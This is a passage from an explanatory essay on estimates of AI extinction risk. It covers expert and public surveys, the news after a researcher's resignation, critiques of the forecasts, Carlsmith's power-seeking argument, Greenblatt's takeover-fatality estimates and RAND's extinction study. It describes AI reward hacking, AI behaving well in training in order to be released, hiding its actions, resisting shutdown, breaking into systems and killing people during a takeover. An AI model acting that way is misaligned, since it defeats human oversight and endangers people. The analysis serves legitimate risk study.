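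| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard lecture, March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies are largely unimpeded, no end date | Median about 50% before, 70% after | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | – | – | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years; by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Rapid progress: 1%, 5%, 10%. Slow: 0.08%, 1%, 2% | – |
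| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, published June 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards | 10% | – |
| Playtech | 103 authors of AI papers, October 2026 | Self-improving AI is a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% "very plausible", 33% "somewhat plausible" | 47% say it exists or will within two years |
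| Omni | 50 Nordic experts, November 2026 | Extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | Three at 60–80%, others low, others gave none | – |

### How a resignation made the numbers news

Until September 2026 few people outside the field had heard of p(doom). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 110 million views within the week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

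Evan Hubinger's support made this harder to dismiss as one man's quarrel with his employers. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI share human values. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as adding that "the risk from present models is low".

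Coxon gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with almost any. Hubinger gave one, but for a longer period. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) combines the two claims into an estimate by researchers of a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity "this decade". The article itself gives Hubinger's actual period, which ends in 2036 rather than 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

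NDTV reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, said there is a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him more tentatively, telling the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" and adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He seems to have been agreeing that the figure was roughly right rather than giving one he had worked out himself. Axios also reports an earlier estimate from him of 10% to 20% for extinction, without an end date.

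Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Other well-known estimates are for vaguer outcomes. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may or may not include human extinction. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%.

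Some of the most worried people gave no figure. According to Common Dreams, Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon and said that plenty of researchers think their own work could end in everybody's death. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In his fuller statement, Christiano says that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it for good, and then "most people could die". Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, claims that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Both claims are conditional, and neither includes a probability that somebody will build it that way.

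The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives no probability, but he thinks that predictions of AGI soon killing everyone are irresponsible. He argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI has improved parts of the machinery by which it learns, but always under human direction, and that nobody has shown the parts can sustain one another without that direction. He compares this with attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals, in which chemists can produce many of the components but are still far from making a cell. His doubts are about whether AI will become capable enough, so they would count for less if it did.

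Shortly before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily halt advanced AI development. The day after the resignation, the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey in which 68% of more than 1,300 likely US voters supported the bill. Axios observed that hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of catastrophe, but that people at AI companies may say "10%" when they have very little idea what the risk is.

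### Who answers, and what they are answering

People who fear AI may be more likely than others to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* examines this possibility for the 2023 edition, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. AI Impacts found the same 5% median among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

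That last check is the most convincing, because it shows that people with a long-standing interest in AI risk didn't produce the median. It can't show what the other 85% would have answered. AI Impacts found differences in who took part, but they don't all bias the results in the same direction. Women responded about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they gave higher risk estimates. In the 2024 survey, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

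The 59 safety leaders' median of 25% depends heavily on who attends such summits, since few people spend a career on preventing AI catastrophe after concluding that there won't be one. Their estimate could still be right, because people who specialize in a risk tend to know more about it than other people do.

People may also be franker when they are anonymous, as Coxon implied when he said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press. But a commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of people working on the problem, pointed out that three earlier surveys were also anonymous and produced notably lower figures. So anonymity alone doesn't explain high estimates.

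The Harvard lecture shows how easily estimates can change. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, 60% of those who had known only a little about the subject chose a higher probability than before, and none chose a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two chose a lower probability and none chose a higher one. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the survey asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which raises the estimate of anyone who expects governments to reduce the risk. The answer ranges also made the change look bigger than it was, since the median rose by twenty points but the mean by only about six.

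Most of the surveys combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines about the 2023 results were all versions of "researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity". The researchers had given 5% to the two outcomes combined. Nobody can tell how much of that was for extinction, since a respondent who thought extinction impossible and disempowerment fairly likely could have given the same number.

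The safety leaders' comments suggest that the split between extinction and disempowerment matters a great deal. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which this person thought might not even be bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences kept shaping the future after humans as they exist today were gone, though a parent would probably call that the end of the world. The respondents didn't agree on what counted as either outcome, so we can't estimate one by subtracting the other from the total.

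The surveys come closer to covering the child's lifetime. AI Impacts asked some respondents about the next hundred years and others about the future without a time limit, and their answers were similar. A hundred years from the 2023 survey is 2123, when a child born in December 2026 would be 96, so that version covers almost exactly the right period.

Some estimates can still be compared. LEAP's catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of people, which includes extinction, so Hubinger, who gives extinction by 2036 more than 10%, must give such a catastrophe at least as much. The median LEAP expert gives it 5% by 2050, even if progress is rapid. The two really do disagree, since Hubinger's probability is at least twice as high and covers 14 fewer years. The gap between Hubinger and the median AI researcher is harder to judge, because the researcher's 10% covers more outcomes, has no time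 limit, and dates from December 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its one-hour time horizon.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

In September 2026 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that forecasters have no special knowledge of this risk. The objection is understandable. An insurer who gives a house a 1% chance of burning down has records of many houses, and a weather forecaster who often says "10%" soon learns whether it rains one time in ten. People forecasting the risk from AI have no records of other civilizations that built superintelligence and no agreed theory from which to calculate the probability, and nobody would be left to check their forecasts if humanity died out.

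Knowing how to build AI doesn't obviously help someone estimate these risks. A researcher who can make a model better at chemistry may know no more than anyone else about what governments would do in a crisis, or how many people could survive one. Hinton and the third group in the Swedish poll more or less concede this. Even the superforecasters earned that name by answering questions that resolved within a few years, and someone can be very good at those without being able to predict what will happen by 2100.

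AI Impacts replies first that the survey shows some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, even if every estimate is a guess. People used to say that none of them were, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax. Its second reply is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that lets a technology go ahead is betting that the risk is low, whether or not anybody writes down a number, and so is a parent who doesn't think about it. AI Impacts would still treat the figures as rough estimates.

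The second reply is right, but it shows only that some number is unavoidable, not where to find a good one. The objection is limited too, because if nobody has special knowledge, nobody knows enough to say that the risk is one in a million. Someone who rejects the surveys because the respondents are guessing can't then feel safe because of a guess of their own. The objection does undermine any decision that depends on whether the true figure is 5% or 10%, since no survey can distinguish between them.

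People may also write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely", because they aren't used to thinking about small probabilities. A risk they believe is one in ten thousand would then be recorded as one in twenty. LEAP suggests that at least some experts can use smaller numbers, since their median estimate was as low as 0.08% for a short period with slow progress. Practised forecasters' greater comfort with small numbers could also explain the roughly tenfold gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022, but the gap could be explained equally well by the experts knowing something that the superforecasters didn't.

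Agreement on a figure is weak evidence unless people reached it independently, as Kauk's study shows. In November 2026 he put AI Impacts' question, without an end date, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers in 2023 had varied five times as much.

The models were trained on much the same text, which probably included the surveys, so counting them as 241 independent experts would wrongly make it seem almost certain that the risk is close to 10%. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks that their estimates are probably an average of what people have written, shaped by the way companies train the models to answer. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. Estimates did rise with the models'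 price, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. This might mean that more capable models contain more information about what AI can do, though Kauk says that his data don't show it.

There is a standard formula for how much a crowd is worth when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r with one another, then for the purpose of averaging they are equivalent to

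n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With no correlation, the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey count as 1,580. With a correlation of only 0.1, they count as about ten. Nobody has measured the real correlation, because that would require knowing the right answer, but 0.1 doesn't seem high for people who read the same papers, go to the same conferences and hear one another's p(doom) at lunch.

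The figures in the news may not be independent either. Hubinger, Hinton and Nanda all gave estimates close to 10% in the same month, when everyone around them was discussing the question and a round number was already circulating. They may have reached their estimates separately, or two of them may have endorsed the third's.

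## Why an AI might take control, and whether it would then kill everyone

Someone who distrusts every survey figure can still examine the reasoning that first made people worry. That reasoning requires two separate arguments, one that AI would take control of the world and one that people would then die.

### The case for a takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the case for expecting a takeover into six premises and gives each a probability of being true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true. A child born in December 2026 will be 43 for most of 2070.

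| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands what power over people would bring, and beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| A version that would never seek power against its makers' wishes is much harder to build than one that would, but still looks worth using | 40% |
| Some of this AI seeks power in unintended ways and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
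| AI permanently disempowers practically everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% a year later. He also found that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from 1% to 40%. Someone who is sure that the AI in the first premise will exist by 2070 would multiply only the other five numbers and get 8%.

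All six premises could be true without anyone dying. Carlsmith defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces what human civilisation could ever become, and he thinks permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be one.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make many of the same points with far more confidence. They expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The research leaders at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully and soon.

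### Will AI have goals at all?

An AI that only answers questions is unlikely to take control. The argument concerns AI that acts to achieve goals, and the simplest reason to expect such AI is that people will pay for it. MIRI adds a deeper reason, which is that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. To keep a month-long project on course through surprises, an AI has to keep choosing actions that lead towards the end result.

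In *Book Review*, a reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The objection to "must" seems right, and Carlsmith himself allows for a world in which people get most of their work done with collections of specialised tools, none of which plans anything. But a takeover could happen even if only some capable AIs had goals, and the leading companies are openly trying to build AIs that do. The reviewer has since added that an Anthropic experiment suggests AI may be starting to want things.

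### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. They don't write its goals into it, so they find out what they have made after training. Carlsmith describes two ways this training can go wrong.

The reward may measure something slightly different from what people want. Researchers who wanted an AI to finish a boat race rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. When people trained another AI to grasp objects, it learned to hold its hand where it only looked to them as if it was grasping. Both mistakes are easy to fix once somebody notices them, but noticing gets harder as the AI's work becomes too complicated for the people rewarding it to follow.

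Even a perfect reward can produce the wrong goal, because the AI may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training. The agent that researchers trained to collect a coin learned instead to go to the coin's usual place. Carlsmith also recounts an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past breeding age, they starved rather than leave.

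Greater intelligence needn't correct a bad goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An AI built to lose at chess would get better at losing if it became more intelligent. The thesis is only about what is possible, so a given training method might still produce decent goals nearly every time.

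The best objection to this step rests on that possibility. Unlike evolution, developers are trying to make something that stays loyal to their purposes, and they can test an AI in thousands of situations and correct what they find. Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he gives the third premise less than even odds.

The reply is that an AI with other goals might behave just as well. If it understands that good behaviour gets it released into the world, where it can do more, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. So good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of good goals than it looks. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice.

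That reply is uncomfortable because it seems to let the pessimist count both good and bad behaviour as grounds for worry. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*). But the claim can be tested in principle. Carlsmith suggests searching for situations that bring out an AI's bad goals, and learning to read its goals from its internal workings. If researchers could do both reliably and kept finding no bad goals, the pessimists ought to change their minds.

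### Why most goals call for power

Whatever its goal, an AI can usually pursue it better with more money, computing power and time, and can't pursue it at all if somebody switches it off. AIs with very different goals therefore have the same reasons to acquire resources and keep themselves running, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

In one simple case, AIs playing hide-and-seek learned to keep a tool from their opponents. OpenAI put two teams of AIs in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps, and rewarded one team for staying out of sight and the other for finding them. It gave no reward for touching the blocks or ramps. The hiders learned to build barriers out of the blocks, and the seekers learned to get over the barriers with a ramp. The hiders, who had no use for the ramp themselves, then learned to lock it away before the seekers could reach it.

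Not every misaligned AI is dangerous in this way. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, sends power only to town A when it should also supply town B. This could badly harm people in town B, but it wouldn't threaten human control of the world. The problem would be different if the AI broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it.

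Critics point out that people are intelligent and mostly don't try to conquer anything. Steven Pinker cites women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge. Carlsmith replies that how much power people seek depends on what they would have to give up to get it. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI that could copy itself and work day and night might find many things that easy. But law, rivals and conscience also hold people back, and some of these might hold an AI back too.

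A more serious possibility is that developers could train AI never to consider such plans, just as the idea of murdering a colleague never occurs to most people at work. Carlsmith hopes for something like this but doubts that it is easy. The AI would need to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet reliably ignore this when planning. Giving AI only short-term goals might be easier, since power usually takes time to pay off. He lists this step among those where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that the argument doesn't show that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene.

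### Whether people could stop it

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks people could keep AI under control. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks well-known people's arguments about AI into individual claims, he expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can start with systems about as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go. He also expects many different groups to build AI, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the safeguards would have to keep working while the AI learned and changed itself and while malicious people tampered with it. But physics rules out perpetual motion, and nobody has proved that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible.

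Carlsmith's view is closer to LeCun's than one might expect. He doesn't assume a sudden leap in ability, and he expects smaller failures to come first and frighten people into acting. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to build fewer reactors, and societies have refrained from cloning people mostly on ethical grounds. He therefore thinks that even after misaligned AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, it would more likely than not fail to disempower humanity.

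He also sees how correction could fail. AI might improve faster than laws and safety methods do. Safer AI might cost more or do less, so that careful companies lose business to careless ones. And a misaligned AI might behave well for years after its release, waiting until seizing power became easy. That last possibility is a problem for LeCun's plan, which requires people to know which of their AI systems are good.

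Yudkowsky and Soares think people may get only one attempt at giving a superintelligence the right goals. In a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler stresses that they think people could solve the problem with enough tries. With most technologies, engineers learn from failures and build a better version. But if the first superintelligence with the wrong goals takes over, nobody will be able to build a corrected one. Practice on weaker AI helps only if the same methods work on a much more capable system, and no one can be sure beforehand that they will.

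Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who also object to forecasts of this risk, make the fullest case for trusting existing institutions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate processes. The last typically takes decades, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they say depends on how much control people give an AI, and a company is unlikely to trust an AI with important decisions before it has proved reliable in minor ones. In the meantime, people can limit each system's access, monitor it and build in ways of stopping it, much as they already do with other dangerous machinery.

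This argument is persuasive about hospitals and power stations, but less so about the AI companies, which use their most capable models for their own research long before anyone else adopts them. It also assumes that people give AI its access, but Hugging Face had not decided to adopt the OpenAI agents that broke into it in July 2026. And we would expect a spotless record in minor jobs both from a reliable AI and from one that was waiting for a chance to take control. Still, OpenAI did pause some of its training after the break-in, which is roughly the kind of correction that Narayanan and Kapoor, LeCun, and Carlsmith would all predict.

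Other critics doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys their objections, which include diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) concludes that nobody had yet observed any of the things the argument requires, such as sustained self-improvement or lethal misalignment that can't be corrected. He wrote this in November 2025, before METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. That speedup is not yet an explosion, but Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on one. A slower rise would give people more time to respond, which would make a takeover less likely but still possible.

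### How confident the conclusion can be

Many of the book's critics accept the risk but reject the near certainty. Others think that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't made their case. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* that they never fully explain some of their premises. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls their thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

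It is hard to justify near certainty about a conclusion that depends on many steps, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. A philosophy blogger who reviewed the book gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that more deliberate efforts also fail, 40% that no near miss leads people to shut the technology down, and 80% that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone. Together these give a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. If he had put every step at 90%, the result would have been 59%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, he would have needed to be about 98% sure of each step.

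But a long chain can also make a risk look smaller than it is. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, the forecaster from the AI Futures Project, argues that Carlsmith's report focuses on what has to go wrong and so draws attention away from what has to go right for people to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Listing the conditions for safety and multiplying their probabilities could just as easily produce a low probability of survival. The steps also tend to be correlated. If ordinary training fails because nobody understands how these systems work, more deliberate efforts will probably fail for the same reason. A forecaster who has just written "30%" for one step may not raise the next number enough, a mistake Carlsmith also warns about.

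Whether ruin is nearly certain may matter less in practice than the argument over it suggests. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book says it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would turn out well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher Will MacAskill rightly answers that the book argues for a much higher chance than that. But 10% is about twice Carlsmith's original estimate, which Carlsmith himself called disturbing.

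### Why an indifferent AI might kill people, and why it might not

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers what would happen to the people alive at the time if misaligned AI did take over. He gives three main reasons why they might die.

People might die in the takeover itself. Killing a large part of the population could make the takeover more likely to succeed. It could also make the AI more secure afterwards, if people could still threaten it or build another AI, which would be a far more dangerous rival than they are. As Carlsmith points out, the AI wouldn't need to hate people to do this. The hide-and-seek AIs had no feelings about ramps either. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people during a takeover than a stronger one, because a stronger one could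 take control without doing so.

People might die later, as a side effect of the AI's industry. An AI with large ambitions could cover the land with factories and power plants until waste heat boiled the oceans, or take the planet apart for materials. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI doesn't care about people at all and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Finally, the AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

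But an AI with all the world's power would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI means to expand into space, that delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. So even a faint concern for people left over from training might be enough for it to spare them.

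The AI might also spare people because someone else would offer it something in return. Greenblatt takes seriously the idea that it could meet aliens who value human survival and would trade for it. He also includes acausal trade, in which parties that can never communicate each do their part of a bargain because they predict that the other will. Readers who find this implausible can leave it out, though that lowers the estimated chance of survival. He doesn't work out any of these reasons in detail.

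An AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to save them. If it were impatient, it might be very reluctant to accept a month's delay to save them. If several AIs were racing one another, any that accepted the delay might lose. Or the AI might intend to protect people but never do it, as often happens with the smallest priorities of human organisations. And a slight concern would do little to protect anyone during the takeover, when killing people might decide whether the AI won.

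### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 80% likely that a slight motive would be enough to protect them from industry. That makes about 70%. After some adjustments, he arrives at these figures, all of which assume that a takeover has happened:

| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
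| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| AI wants people dead, or something equivalent | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share who die is

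0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. This doesn't mean that he thinks half of humanity would probably die. It is an average over futures in which everyone dies, futures in which hardly anyone does, and some in between.

Greenblatt's definitions affect how a parent should read these numbers. "Takeover" means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and it doesn't include power that people sell to them in deals the AIs largely honour. He would also count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to adore it or copied them into computers against their will, but not if they chose to live on as computer copies.

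Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if every human is dead within 300 years because of it. A child born in 2026 could therefore live to 90 under AI rule and die before an extinction that he would still count. This makes his 25% an upper limit on the chance, given a takeover, that extinction happens in her lifetime. The 50% figure is closer to what a parent would want to know, because it is about people alive now. He describes his notes as fairly low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

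### The case that nearly everyone would die

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gives at most a 10–15% chance that AI would care about people even a little, where Greenblatt gives 85%. His main reason is that getting an AI to care about humans for their own sake is a large part of alignment, and if developers had managed that, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. Since Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no motive to spare people would end up killing all of them, the commenter's figure alone would put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 85% or more.

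Another reply, on a discussion forum, reaches about 89% expected deaths by a different route. Its writer gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He thinks outcomes in the middle are unlikely because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so an AI would either lose early or have to kill everyone. He adds that once armies, hospitals and power grids had collapsed, nothing would protect the survivors. He compares this with plane crashes, in which either nobody dies or, quite often, everybody does.

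Getting 89% from his figures means excluding the whole 63%, which assumes that no takeover would kill fewer than 1% of people. Only the remaining 37 points count as takeovers, and nearly everyone dies in most of those. But one of the disputed cases is an AI strong enough to win without a fight. If a quarter of the 63% were bloodless takeovers, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 62%. Plane crashes may also be a poor guide, since disasters that spread through a population often stop partway. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people.

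Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI with some concern for people would probably do them no good. They argue that an AI could care about something close to human welfare but not quite the same. It might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of the world, or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might keep humans but edit them to suit its taste, much as kind-hearted people might edit the parasites out of nature if they could. They also think people would not be useful to it. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they argue that an AI with a taste for art would not keep us to make it, because a superintelligence could find better ways of getting whatever it liked about art.

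Transformer's *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a good explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. They do have a partial one, since they think people's fondness for nature is mixed with other preferences and wouldn't lead them to leave it as it is. But that argument is about what sort of life the survivors would have. In several of their examples, people survive in conditions they would never have chosen, some of which may be worse than death. The examples are much more convincing as evidence that an AI's slight concern for people wouldn't produce a good future than as evidence that everybody would die. Greenblatt would count some of the edited humans as dead, so he and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree partly about what death is.

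### How much depends on malice

If Greenblatt is roughly right, very little of the extinction risk comes from AIs that want people dead. He puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at 25%, and such AIs account for 4 of those percentage points. Even those 4 include AIs that bear people no ill will, such as one that remakes them into something it prefers. He thinks training might produce wishes about people because people are so prominent in it, but that an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the humans who happen to be alive. If no AI had such wishes, the chance of extinction after a takeover would still be about 20%.

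The estimate depends much more on the chance that AI cares slightly about humans than on the chance of malice. Removing malice lowers the estimate by a few points, while replacing Greenblatt's 85% chance of slight care with the commenter's 10–15% more than triples it.

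## Whether human extinction could be carried out

Greenblatt estimates what an AI in control of the world would be willing to do to people, and largely assumes that it could kill everyone. That assumption needs its own argument, because killing every human is much harder than killing most of them.

### Why the last survivors matter

People live in deserts, in the Arctic and on remote islands, and some have very little contact with everyone else. *Extinction of the Human Species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, concludes that extinction would take events that were very improbable in the past or have never happened. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody in every environment where people live, and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh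 thinks some possible catastrophes are too large to avoid or defend against at present.

A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, according to *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American opinion piece by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. With a little over eight billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99.99% would leave more than 800,000, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. But even in the first disaster, a given child would have only a one in 10,000 chance of surviving.

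Humans have survived every natural disaster so far, including the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago, when they had stone tools. Remoteness protects people from disasters that spread and then fade, but it might protect them much less from an AI that could plan, look for survivors, and still be there ten years later.

### What RAND found

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the most direct attempt so far to work out whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer led the study, with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They defined extinction as the death of every human, so a global collapse didn't count. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

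They examined three kinds of threat:

- **Nuclear.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, and people are too numerous and too scattered for these to hit everyone. Even if all of them exploded, the team thinks that the fallout and the nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
- **Biological.** They couldn't determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the disease would have to reach them anyway.
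- **Environmental.** Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. Deliberate heating on a far larger scale could leave them nowhere to go. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though it wasn't clear to them how AI would help bring it about.

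These results are less comforting than the usual summary that AI is unlikely to wipe us out. The team more or less dismissed one threat, left another open, and found the third physically possible. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario can be a serious danger without being conclusive. The team also considered the threats mainly one at a time. They acknowledge that somebody trying to cause extinction might combine them, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

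According to Vermeer, an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

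The study assumes that people would respond fairly well. Communities would isolate themselves, families would move as the climate changed, and international monitors would watch for dangerous industrial activity. An AI that met the third condition might weaken that response by misleading the people involved.

The assumptions about AI are mostly based on present conditions. AI runs on power stations, data centres and supply chains that people maintain. According to RAND's report, if enough of those people died, this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would stop working before it could reach the survivors. This is a strong protection today, but it could disappear within the child's lifetime. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. An AI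 wouldn't need to automate every occupation before it could do without people, because some, such as hairdressing, would presumably be of no use to it.

The first condition, intent, also excludes a lot. The RAND study concludes that none of the three threats could plausibly cause extinction unless somebody were deliberately seeking it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who intends to kill: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. The industrial expansion behind most of Greenblatt's extinction estimate belongs in the last category, and the RAND study doesn't really address it.

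### From a first failure to extinction

For catastrophes that begin with something going wrong, Sienicki and Sienicki lay out the steps an argument would have to establish:

1. AI activity becomes hazardous.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. Civilisation as a whole suffers a catastrophe.
6. Efforts to preserve what is left, or to recover, also fail.
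7. Humanity goes extinct, or permanently loses its civilisation or its say over the future.

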